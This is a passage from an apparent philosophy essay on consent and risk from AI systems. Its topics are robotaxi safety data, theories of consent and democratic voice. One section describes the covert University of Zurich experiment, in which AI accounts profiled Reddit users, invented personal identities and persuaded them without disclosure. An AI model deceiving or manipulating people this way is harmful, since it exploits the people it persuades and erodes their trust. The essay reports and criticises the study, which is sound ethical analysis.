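The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gave a different answer in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He holds that everyone has a *prima facie* right, one that stands unless something overrides it, that others not expose her to risk. A fair social practice of risk-taking can override this right if it works to her own advantage. His model is driving, where you may drive where I walk and, in exchange, I may drive where you walk. If each of us gains more from our own driving than we lose from the other's, neither of us has a complaint.

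On this criterion, the robotaxi fleet is acceptable to the 800,000 residents who ride, because their yearly risk falls from 142.5 to 65 in a million. The other 200,000 face extra risk and get no safety benefit, so the fleet is not acceptable to them.

Critics can object that the verdict depends on how broadly the practice is defined. A woman who never rides in a car still eats food delivered by lorry and may one day need an ambulance, so she probably gains overall if the practice is "modern transport". But almost any risky business could pass a test that broad, including one that took reckless risks with her life. A defender of Hansson can answer by asking only whether she gains from what the newcomer adds. This narrower test is more useful, and it also gives the company a way to justify the risk it imposes. It could pay for safer crossings, or make its cars turn more slowly near pedestrians,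 until the 200,000 gained as well.

### Justifying a risk to each person

Under T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints never add up to a large one. To choose between policies, we compare the strongest complaint against each and pick the policy for which it is weakest. This protects individuals from a majority that would gain a little from harming them, but applying it to risk requires deciding whether people make their complaints before or after they know who is harmed.

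On the *ex ante* view, people exposed to a risk complain before anyone knows the outcome, and each discounts the harm by the chance that it will happen to her. On the *ex post* view, they complain as if the expected outcome had already happened. If somebody is practically certain to die, that person's complaint has the full weight of a death, even though nobody yet knows who that person is.

*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) retells a case that Johann Frick uses to defend the ex ante view. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine, and there is time to make only one of two. The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second leaves 999 in 1,000 children completely well but does not work for the rest, who die. Most people would choose the second, and each child has reason to prefer it beforehand. But about a thousand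 children will die if it is used, and they have a stronger complaint than children left with a paralysed leg, so the ex post view seems to favour the first.

Sophia Reibetanz Moreau's case counts against judging complaints ex ante, by the risk each person faces beforehand. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one mine. You can clear it, but doing so will give you pneumonia. The explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as the pneumonia would be for you. Each labourer has a 1% chance of being that victim, so ex ante his complaint is only a tenth as strong as yours, and you may leave the mine in place. That seems wrong, because you know that one of them will suffer the full harm, even though you don't know which one.

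The hypothetical fleet is permissible on both views, though for different reasons. Ex ante, a resident who never rides can object to an added risk of ten in a million, but a rider has a stronger objection to keeping human drivers, which would add a risk of 77.5 in a million. However, Endörfer adopts Yunmeng Cai's condition that people can reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk. If slower turns would bring pedestrian deaths back to 0.3 with little loss of benefit, the 200,000 could reject a fleet that did not slow down.

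Judged ex post, somebody dies under either policy, so the strongest complaints are equal. Endörfer allows numbers to break such a tie. He gives the example of ambulances, which should be free to speed if speeding causes one death but prevents two. The tie-break favors the fleet, because 60 people die with it and 120 without it. Not all contractualists accept tie-breaking, because it reintroduces counting lives. If the fleet saved no lives and only made rides cheaper, Endörfer's view would forbid it, since no passenger loses anything comparable to a life by paying a higher fare.

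#### What the company owes afterwards

Endörfer's main argument is about compensation. In the example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm when a piece of an aircraft falls on him. He is one of ten million people who live under flight paths, each with a one in a million chance of such an injury. The airlines could pay $500,000 to each person hit, or 50 cents in advance to everyone at risk. Either way, each person's expected payment is 50 cents. An ex ante contractualist therefore seems to have no ground to insist on the first scheme, and would have to prefer the second if the airlines raised the advance payment to a dollar. But it would be callous to tell Jeb after the accident that he has already been paid his dollar.

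One reply is that most people dislike risk and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer answers that they would prefer a large enough payment in advance, perhaps $10,000. Those payments would cost $100 billion, while compensating the ten people the airlines expect to injure would cost only $5 million. Endörfer says contractualists can't appeal to that difference, because their theory doesn't let them add up small costs spread over many payers. He is right about the theory, but in practice no airline would offer such terms, so the two views will usually recommend the same insurance.

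Suikkanen proposes combining them by letting people complain about both the harm they suffer and the risks they have to live with. A robotaxi company would then owe pedestrians reasonable precautions beforehand and owe damages to anyone its cars injured.

### If pedestrians gain as well

The last column of the table describes a fleet that kills 0.2 pedestrians per 100 million miles instead of 0.4. Everyone's risk falls, including that of people who never ride, and most of the disagreement disappears. The total is better still, nobody has an ex ante complaint against the switch, and the added safety alone meets Hansson's requirement of a personal advantage. Even a threshold of 25 in a million, which would forbid human driving, would permit this fleet.

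The fleet still kills 20 pedestrians a year, and some of them would have lived if humans had kept driving. Nozick and Endörfer would both say the company owes something to the people it injures, however many others it spares. But the case for keeping the cars out is now very weak, so it matters a great deal whether real robotaxis make pedestrians safer.

### What the crash data show

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

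| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury crashes with motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes overall and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. These figures count every crash involving a Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault.

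The benchmark comes from police records and traffic counts in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the injury crash figures for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. This adjustment uses a national estimate that may not be accurate for every city, but without it the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, and the reduction for pedestrians about 89%.

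Independent researchers have reached similar conclusions using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed the Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported, instead of adjusting the human figures. Their employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistency about which crashes count as reportable.

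Some of the apparent benefit comes from empty cars, with nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that 52% of the driverless crashes in federal reports involved no passenger. Among the crashes Jang compared, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, against 66% of the human ones, but the driverless share rose to 44% when a passenger was aboard. Empty seats therefore explained about 42% of the gap. Empty seats cannot explain the results for pedestrians and cyclists, who are outside the car either way.

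Average human drivers may not be the right comparison, since the average includes drunk and exhausted people. Streetsblog's coverage treats the human driver as too low a bar. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that United Nations and European Union rules set a higher one, a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle. But those rules concern the *overall* risk to occupants and other road users. Read literally, they could admit the first invented fleet even though it endangers pedestrians more. Nobody has good mileage figures for careful drivers alone. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the nearest evidence, a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than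 cars overall and 90% fewer than recent cars with modern safety equipment.

#### What is too rare to measure

Deaths are still too rare to compare, and Waymo does not report them separately. If human drivers killed 0.3 pedestrians per 100 million miles, as in the invented city, we would expect them to kill 0.8 over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 44% chance of killing none. A death rate a third higher would raise the expected number only to 1.1, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The fall in injuries makes a rise in deaths unlikely but does not rule it out.

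The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven only a limited number of miles. It covers only Waymo, and a good record for Waymo is not evidence about rivals with different software. IIHS notes that Waymo's competitors do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

### The argument that delay costs lives

In September 2026 Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. The number is an estimate based on crashes that did not happen, so nobody can identify the 841 people, but its rough size is credible. If robotaxis prevent injuries, keeping them off the road also harms people.

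Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers* (2026) that people expect automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

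Waymo's own figures imply that its cars avoid about one crash with a serious injury or a death for every five million miles they drive. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported earlier in the year, a year's delay would mean about 42 more of these crashes. This assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile that a person would have driven, which is too generous, because the cars also drive empty and some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus. But Waymo's injury rate is so low that its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injuries rose.

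This is a strong argument against waiting for perfection, because an official who keeps out a safer car also exposes people to risk and owes them a reason. It is weaker as an argument that a company may therefore put its cars on the street, because doing good does not by itself create a right over particular people, as Simmons's comparison with a business showed. A company can't ask every pedestrian for consent, but it still needs permission from someone entitled to give it.

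A good average also reveals little about the risk that remains. The seven pedestrians in Waymo's injury crashes are not necessarily among the 93 whom human drivers would have hit, so some of them might have been safe with human drivers on the road instead. They can ask whether the company could have avoided their crashes at little expense, and the overall reduction of 86 does not answer that question. A city could reasonably admit the cars because they save lives and still require slower turns, published mileage and prompt payment to the injured.

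### When the risk runs one way

Hansson's exchange works for ordinary driving because most drivers are pedestrians at other times of the day. A company that operates a fleet is never a pedestrian, and its engineers may live in a city where it has no cars. When the car is empty, nobody on the company's side is in danger.

The risks of human driving were never fully reciprocal either. Children and blind people have always faced traffic without imposing the same risk on anyone, and a driver who hits a pedestrian seldom gets hurt. Robotaxis may help some of these people, since a blind person can ride alone in one. It also makes sense to look for reciprocity between pedestrians and passengers, who are mostly the same people, rather than between pedestrians and the company. In the invented city, this answers the objection for 800,000 of the residents.

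The company's incentives are a separate problem. A careless driver can lose her life, her licence or her liberty, while a careless company can lose money and its permit, and only if the law takes them away. The company can also make the same mistake in every car at once, whereas human drivers mostly make their own. Liability can partly replace the deterrent that shared danger creates among drivers. If the first hypothetical fleet had to pay $10 million for every pedestrian it killed, it would owe $400 million a year, or four cents a mile, and would have good reason to spend money on gentler turns.

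The same imbalance exists on the wiring forum. A member who answers a question herself will probably need an answer from someone else later, so she has some reason to keep the standard of answers high. A user who sends an agent to answer questions and build his reputation may never read the forum or rewire a socket on its advice.

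## Who can consent, and what counts as consent

Consent allows people to do things to one another that would otherwise be wrong. A boxer may punch his opponent, and a surgeon may cut open her patient. If everyone near an AI agent had agreed to the risk, how that risk compares with the benefits would matter much less. Few of them have explicitly agreed, so defenders of agents usually appeal to something weaker. They argue that people agreed by their conduct, that they would agree if asked, or that a public body agreed for them.

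Medical and research ethics commonly set four conditions for valid consent:

- *Information*: the person knows what she is agreeing to, including the main risks.
- *Competence*: she can understand and weigh that information, as a small child or an unconscious patient cannot.
- *Voluntariness*: nobody forces, threatens or deceives her into agreeing.
- *An acceptable way to refuse*: saying no would not cost her too much.

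People can be free from threats and still have no reasonable way to refuse. If one company owns the only well in a village, it may deal honestly with the villagers and never threaten them, but they can hardly turn down its terms.

Consent also has a scope. A patient who agrees to lose her appendix has not agreed to lose a kidney.

### Express consent

A robotaxi passenger gives *express consent*, which is consent given in words or by an equivalent act such as tapping "accept". She knows the car has no driver, and she can usually take an ordinary taxi instead. The weakest part of her consent is how informed it is, because few people read the terms and most robotaxi companies do not publish the mileage she would need to judge the risk.

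A person's consent covers only the risk to herself. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues point out in *Mutual Benefit* (2024) that a company testing driverless cars can ask each rider for informed consent but cannot feasibly ask every member of the public whom the car might meet. Likewise, a shop that knowingly accepts an agent's order consents to deal with the agent only on its own behalf, not on behalf of rival buyers.

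The rival buyer's case also shows that a lack of consent is not always grounds for complaint. She never agreed to compete with other humans for the tickets either, and losing them fairly to another person would not wrong her. Consent matters where a person already has a claim, for example over her body or her private information. The pedestrian has such a claim against a car, but the rival buyer has one only if the agent breaks the rules of the sale or the rules themselves are unfair.

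### Tacit consent

John Locke gave the classic account of *tacit consent*, consent inferred from conduct instead of words. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly agrees to obey its laws while there, even someone "barely travelling freely on the highway". A robotaxi company might similarly argue that a pedestrian who knows about the cars and still walks down the street has tacitly consented to them.

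Even if Locke is right, his traveller agrees only to obey the law, not to accept whatever risks other travellers bring. David Hume doubted that the traveller agrees to anything. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he compared a poor labourer who stays in his country to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man can leave only by jumping into the sea, so staying aboard doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority. The labourer has little more choice, because he speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on his wages.

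Hume's objection leaves room for tacit consent where refusing is easy. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), Simmons gives the example of a chairman who tells his board that he is moving next week's meeting and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, everyone has consented. Simmons sets out conditions that silence must meet to count as consent, and a well-run forum meets them much better than a street does.

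| Simmons's condition | Walking down a street with robotaxis | Saying nothing after a forum announces a plan to admit labelled agents |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear that someone is asking for consent, and the person knows it | No, people walk there to get to work | Yes, for members who see the announcement |
| There is a reasonable time to object, and people know how | No | Yes, in a thread that stays open for a month |
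| It is clear when that time ends | No | Yes, the announcement gives the date |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | No, the only way is to keep off the street | Yes, a member writes a reply |
| Objecting does not cost too much | No, someone who stays at home may lose her job | Yes, an objector keeps her membership |

Walking on a street with robotaxis therefore does not count as consent to them. The forum comes much closer to getting consent, but a member who was on holiday that month has not consented, and neither has one who objected and was overruled.

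Human drivers lack this consent too, so ordinary traffic needs another justification, such as Hansson's fair exchange of risks or Kant's case for common laws. A robotaxi company would have to show that the same justification applies to its cars.

### Hypothetical consent

*Hypothetical consent* is the agreement people would give under stated conditions. For example, a well-informed pedestrian would probably accept robotaxis that made every resident safer.

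The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose on Monday you would have sold a painting for $100 because you did not know its value. On Tuesday you learn it is a masterpiece. Nobody can make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have agreed on Monday.

Dworkin allowed that hypothetical agreement can still help make a point about fairness. In his example, two poker players find mid-hand that the pack is a card short. The first wants to abandon the hand, but the second refuses because he is about to win. The first might naturally reply that the second would have agreed to abandon it if they had discussed the problem beforehand. An agreement he never made can't bind him, but the reply shows that the proposal is fair and that he resists it only because of the cards he holds.

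For robotaxis, hypothetical consent is evidence that a policy is reasonable, and so a reason for a public body to adopt it, but it doesn't by itself give the company permission. The evidence also depends on the conditions under which people are imagined to consent. A company can describe an imaginary pedestrian who cares only about injury statistics, while a real one may also care about noise, cameras on the street, or who makes the decisions.

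Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious patient, because they cannot ask her and waiting could kill her. But if they find a card in her purse that refuses the treatment, they must not give it, because an actual refusal overrides a guess about what someone would have said.

### What a body can agree to for others

Legislatures, councils and moderators often decide for people without asking them. Locke held that a majority's decision binds everyone who has joined the community. Simmons would accept that only for people who had actually joined.

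On either view, a group's power to consent for its members has limits. A legislature may raise a speed limit, a general rule that exposes everyone to slightly more danger, but it may not enroll a particular resident in a drug trial, because only she can consent to that. A robotaxi permit resembles the speed limit more than the drug trial, provided the risk is modest and the rule treats residents alike. Such a permit gives a resident who voted against it a reason to tolerate the cars, but it would be misleading to say she consented.

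Moderators can change a forum's posting rules or suspend them for a researcher, but they cannot consent on a member's behalf to a stranger searching her old posts for clues to her religion.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a symbol called a delta to replies that change their minds.

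The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked. Software chose posts that the models could answer without recent knowledge and assigned each at random to one of three conditions. In the *generic* condition, the models saw only the post. In the *personalised* condition, another model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views. In the *community-aligned* condition, the researchers used a model they had trained on comments that had won deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a delay of ten minutes to three hours. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

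| Condition | Share of comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers answered 1,061 posts, but these rates cover only 478 because they excluded posts that users later deleted. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts wrote 1,783 comments and won 137 deltas, or about 8%. This lower rate includes comments on deleted posts and some comments that Reddit had hidden from other users. It is still well above the human rate, so the models were probably persuasive, though Alpert and Adams (2025) suggest in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* that some of the users they persuaded may also have been bots. Personalisation, the most intrusive part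 of the design, made no clear difference.

The accounts also made up personal histories. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments in the public archive and found that 43% claimed some personal, professional or social identity.

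#### Approval and reactions

The researchers said that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, however, the university said that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the researchers did not follow it. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from the arguments about values that the committee had reviewed to personalised ones without consulting it again.

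The forum bans undisclosed AI content. The researchers wrote to its moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing the experiment, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. In their announcement, *META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team wrote that they would have refused permission if asked. They called the forum "a decidedly human space", filed an ethics complaint, and asked the university to apologise and to advise against publication.

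Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. Its systems had already caught many of them. Reddit hid the posts of 21 of the researchers' original 34 accounts within two weeks, as Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*.

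The ethics committee gave the lead researcher a formal warning but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. It also promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments. The university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that the researchers were therefore responsible, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The researchers eventually apologised, dropped their plans to publish and promised to stop using the data, as Research Live reported in *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

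#### Would asking have spoiled the study?

The researchers' main defence was that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. Earlier experiments had mostly used paid volunteers in artificial settings, whereas a real manipulator would give no warning. The researchers thought the danger of AI persuasion was serious enough to justify breaking the forum's rule.

Research ethics allows some studies to proceed without consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst lists what she would check before allowing this. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be valuable enough to justify the study. Afterwards, the researchers should explain what they did to the participants as soon as possible and let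 them withdraw their data. Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk.

Other methods could answer much of the question. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) obtained informed consent from every participant but did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. People can agree to have a detail withheld from them, which bioethicists call *authorised deception*.

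Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) went further in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruiting 3,160 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. The participants knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, which Velez and colleagues accept as a limitation. So the Zurich researchers were right that consent makes a study somewhat less realistic, but the loss was small enough for a covert, months-long experiment to go ahead with people who had signed up for one.

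The defence also doesn't explain why the researchers did not ask the moderators. A private message to a few volunteers would not have alerted the people whose opinions were being studied. The moderators might have refused, but that is a poor reason for not asking them.

Members of r/changemyview invite arguments against their opinions, which gives the researchers a better defence, though they mentioned it only briefly. But a poster who asks for counterarguments has not asked strangers to profile her, and she cannot properly weigh a rape survivor's testimony if there is no survivor. The prompt for the profiling model also falsely stated that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

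#### Which consent was missing

Neither the individuals nor the community consented. The individuals had claims over their personal information and against being deceived. Community members relied on a rule, and breaking it affected even people who never encountered one of the accounts. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes her and a moderator, who said that the forum gladly helps researchers who ask first.

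Consent from the moderators could not have replaced consent from the posters, or vice versa. Even with the moderators' permission, the researchers would have needed a separate justification for profiling individual members. The accounts would also have broken a rule that protected everyone else, even if every poster in the study had agreed to take part.

It is reasonable to doubt that a few unelected volunteers can consent to something new on behalf of 3.8 million people, but there is much less reason to doubt that they can refuse it, because a refusal only upholds the rules under which members joined. Hurst compares the volunteers to school administrators, whom any researcher would ask before walking into a classroom.

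### Public roads as experiments

Companies that test cars on public roads also study people who have not agreed to take part. Marres (2020) explains in *Co-existence or displacement* that some philosophers and sociologists describe the introduction of any new technology as a social experiment, because its consequences emerge only gradually. For example, laboratory tests could not have shown how robotaxis would affect a city's traffic.

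The best-known harm from such a test happened on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. The employee who was supposed to take over in an emergency had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

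Stilgoe and Mladenović (2022), in *The politics of autonomous vehicles*, trace the death to choices that Uber's managers and engineers made about acceptable safety. Braking for every uncertain object makes the ride uncomfortable, because the car will often brake for things like plastic bags, but a car that ignores uncertain objects will sometimes fail to brake for a person. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to reduce false alarms. The delay made the ride smoother for the people inside the car, who had agreed to be there, but put people outside at greater risk without their consent.

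The case is useful mainly as an example of poor collective consent, since it is old and reveals little about how safely a Waymo car drives in 2026. Arizona's governor welcomed Uber's cars in 2016, after California stopped them for lack of a permit. He had some authority to speak for residents, but the state demanded very little information about the tests it was allowing.

#### Conditions for a responsible experiment

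The philosopher Ibo van de Poel asked what could justify an experiment on a whole society, where researchers cannot get everyone's informed consent. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) lists sixteen conditions. Several concern harm: the experimenters should have no other reasonable way to learn the same thing, contain the risks, expand slowly, and be able and willing to stop. Others stand in for individual consent. The people affected should know about the experiment, have some influence over it, and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should also approve it. Vulnerable people should get extra protection, and the experimenters should reverse any harm or compensate for it.

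Uber's test was poorly contained because its main safeguard was one bored employee. Letting people withdraw is the hardest condition for any road test to meet, although some British trials came close. Marres notes that organisers often closed the streets while the cars were running, so that pedestrians could see what was happening and go another way. That works for a short trial, but pedestrians can't avoid a robotaxi service that operates all day across a city.

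Jack Stilgoe, a British researcher on technology policy, argued in The Conversation that public experiments with driverless cars need *social learning* as much as the machine learning that improves the software. By social learning, he means that a city finds out whether the cars solve more problems than they create. At the time, driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors company, were blocking fire engines and buses in San Francisco. The city mostly heard about these incidents from residents and online videos, because the companies had few duties to report them.

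#### Data in return for the use of the road

Goedicke and colleagues propose that companies share road data with the public, partly as compensation and partly as a means of control. They start from emergency medicine, where researchers who test treatments on unconscious patients cannot get the patients' consent, so American rules require a review board's approval, consultation with the local community and publication of the results. Goedicke and colleagues think that approval by a public authority can serve a similar purpose on the roads, but only if the authority knows what it is approving.

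How much a company shares would depend on what happened:

- During normal driving, it would report basic information in something close to real time, such as how its cars interact with other road users and where the road is damaged.
- When a human had to take over, it would give enough detail for rival companies to reconstruct the scene and test their own software on it.
- After a collision, it would share as much as possible within a week or two.

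An independent organisation would hold the data, as the non-profit MITRE does for American aviation safety. The proposal is a response to reports that were too vague to learn from. Goedicke and colleagues found that many of the reports Waymo had filed in California after humans took over from its software described only an "unwanted movement of the vehicle".

Shared data is a good substitute for the information that consent requires, and it could prevent one company from repeating another's mistake. It is less convincing as compensation, because the main beneficiaries would be city planners, researchers and competing companies rather than the cyclist with a broken wrist. The emergency comparison is also imperfect. An unconscious patient cannot speak for herself and may benefit directly from the treatment, whereas pedestrians are able to answer but are too numerous for the company to ask.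 Sharing may also create a new consent problem, since the cars' cameras record people who never agreed to appear in a database. Goedicke and colleagues suggest releasing totals, such as the number of pedestrians on a street, which would protect people's privacy but reveal less about near misses.

### If everyone had a veto

Requiring consent from everyone affected would give each person a veto. Hansson made this objection in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), arguing that a rule designed for a doctor and one patient does not suit projects that affect large groups. In a city of a million people, even if each resident had only a one in a million chance of refusing, the chance that all would agree would be about 37%. A single holdout could also demand a large payment to consent, however small her own risk.

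A veto also favours the status quo, even though keeping safer vehicles off the road has its own risks. This objection is much weaker for r/changemyview, where the moderators could have refused the researchers without endangering anyone.

The difficulty of asking a million pedestrians for consent does not excuse a company or forum from getting individual consent where it easily can. A forum can let each member choose whether to see agents' posts, and a shop can let each seller decide whether to accept agents' orders.

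When it is impossible to ask everyone for consent, people can still claim part of what consent would have given them, including the information that comes with *notice*. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, responding to the Reddit experiment, said that people deserve to know when anyone, whether a scientist, a company or a stranger with a language model, has systematically influenced their lives. Notice should normally come beforehand, because people who learn about an experiment 40 days after it ended had no chance to avoid it.

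*Reversibility* replaces the freedom to change one's mind. A pedestrian cannot withdraw from a robotaxi service, but a city can issue a permit that expires after a year unless officials renew it. *Compensation* replaces the terms she might have bargained for. People who are hurt should receive it without having to sue a large company.

Those three requirements could all hold even if a company listened to nobody. A city might publish every crash, renew permits annually and pay the injured promptly, while residents who wanted the cars to slow down near schools had no way to make that happen. A veto protects one part of consent, the power to refuse. The nearest substitute for that power is *voice*, a real opportunity to influence the rules. A resident with a voice cannot stop a fleet alone, but the people who make the rules must hear and answer her objection before they decide.

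## Who should have a say, and at what level

A dissatisfied customer can take her business elsewhere, or she can stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses *exit* and *voice* in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Voice matters most to people who cannot easily leave. A shopper who dislikes a website's agents can shop elsewhere, but a resident who dislikes the robotaxis on her street would have to move and perhaps change jobs, and the cars might reach her new street a year later.

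Leaving a forum takes seconds, but a member who leaves loses her reputation and connections there. Hirschman also observed that easy exit can weaken voice, because those who care most about quality often leave first. If the most careful members leave the wiring forum when agents arrive, the remaining members may not object to the agents.

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey doubt that exit can usually replace voice. They accept that consumers can put pressure on a business by leaving, but point out that voice conveys more information. A shop that loses a sale doesn't learn whether the customer disliked the price, the delivery or the agent. The threat of exit can also strengthen voice. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest that easier divorce may have improved negotiations within marriages. Moderators who could move their forum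 to another host would likewise bargain better with the company that runs it.

### The all-affected principle

The pedestrian seems to deserve a voice because the robotaxis affect her. Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the modern version in 1970 and immediately saw that it might give people a vote in other countries' elections. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

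Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the group of affected people has no limit. Imagine that a city must put a robotaxi pick-up zone on either Elm Street or Oak Street. The street it chooses will get extra traffic, and nothing will change on the other. Nobody can say whom the decision affects until the city has made it, which is too late to give them a say. If the city invites both streets because the decision might affect either, by the same reasoning it would also have to invite people across town and abroad, because it could have spent the money on a bus shelter or a clinic there. Goodin concluded that, ideally, almost every person alive would have a vote on "virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world" (quoted in Lagerspetz, *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, 2015).

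Goodin knew that a worldwide vote was impractical and wanted institutions to come as close to it as they could. Lagerspetz replies that the principle then no longer shows where to draw the boundaries of a voting group, which is what people wanted it for. If the whole world cannot vote on a pick-up zone, it does not follow that the nation should vote on it instead of the town.

In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius proposes that a decision affects a person if she would be better off under one of the available options than under another. Residents of both streets have a stake in the choice between Elm and Oak, whichever wins, while people across town don't, so the city can identify who is affected before it decides. This avoids a worldwide vote, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever writes the options. If the city asks only "Elm or Oak?", residents of both streets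 can vote but can't choose "neither". They also need some influence over which options are offered.

Including too many people can also take control away from the people a decision affects. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people, with a million unaffected people also voting. Goodin thought this would do no harm, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz answers that real people also vote from prejudice or a wish to interfere. Even a million random votes would typically leave one side ahead by several hundred. If all 1,000 affected people agreed, the random votes would still defeat them about one time in six. If they split 600 to 400, the smaller group would win about 42% of the time.

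### Nozick's suitors

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick denies that being affected by a decision gives anyone a right to a say in it. If four men propose to the same woman, her answer matters greatly to all of them, but they do not get to vote on whom she marries. The conductor Arturo Toscanini could retire without his orchestra's permission, even though most of the musicians would probably have to take worse jobs. If you lend your bus to a group for a year, you may take it back at the end, however much they have come to depend on it. In each case somebody already has the right to decide. Nozick adds that people who move to a privately owned town have no right to help run it unless the owner's rules give them one.

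A company that has spent ten years telling members that the forum on its servers is theirs has some duty to hear them before it admits agents and changes what they built. The forum does resemble the private town, and that comparison suggests the company could admit agents without asking anyone. But the people who borrowed the bus knew when they had to return it, and the company has given its members no such warning.

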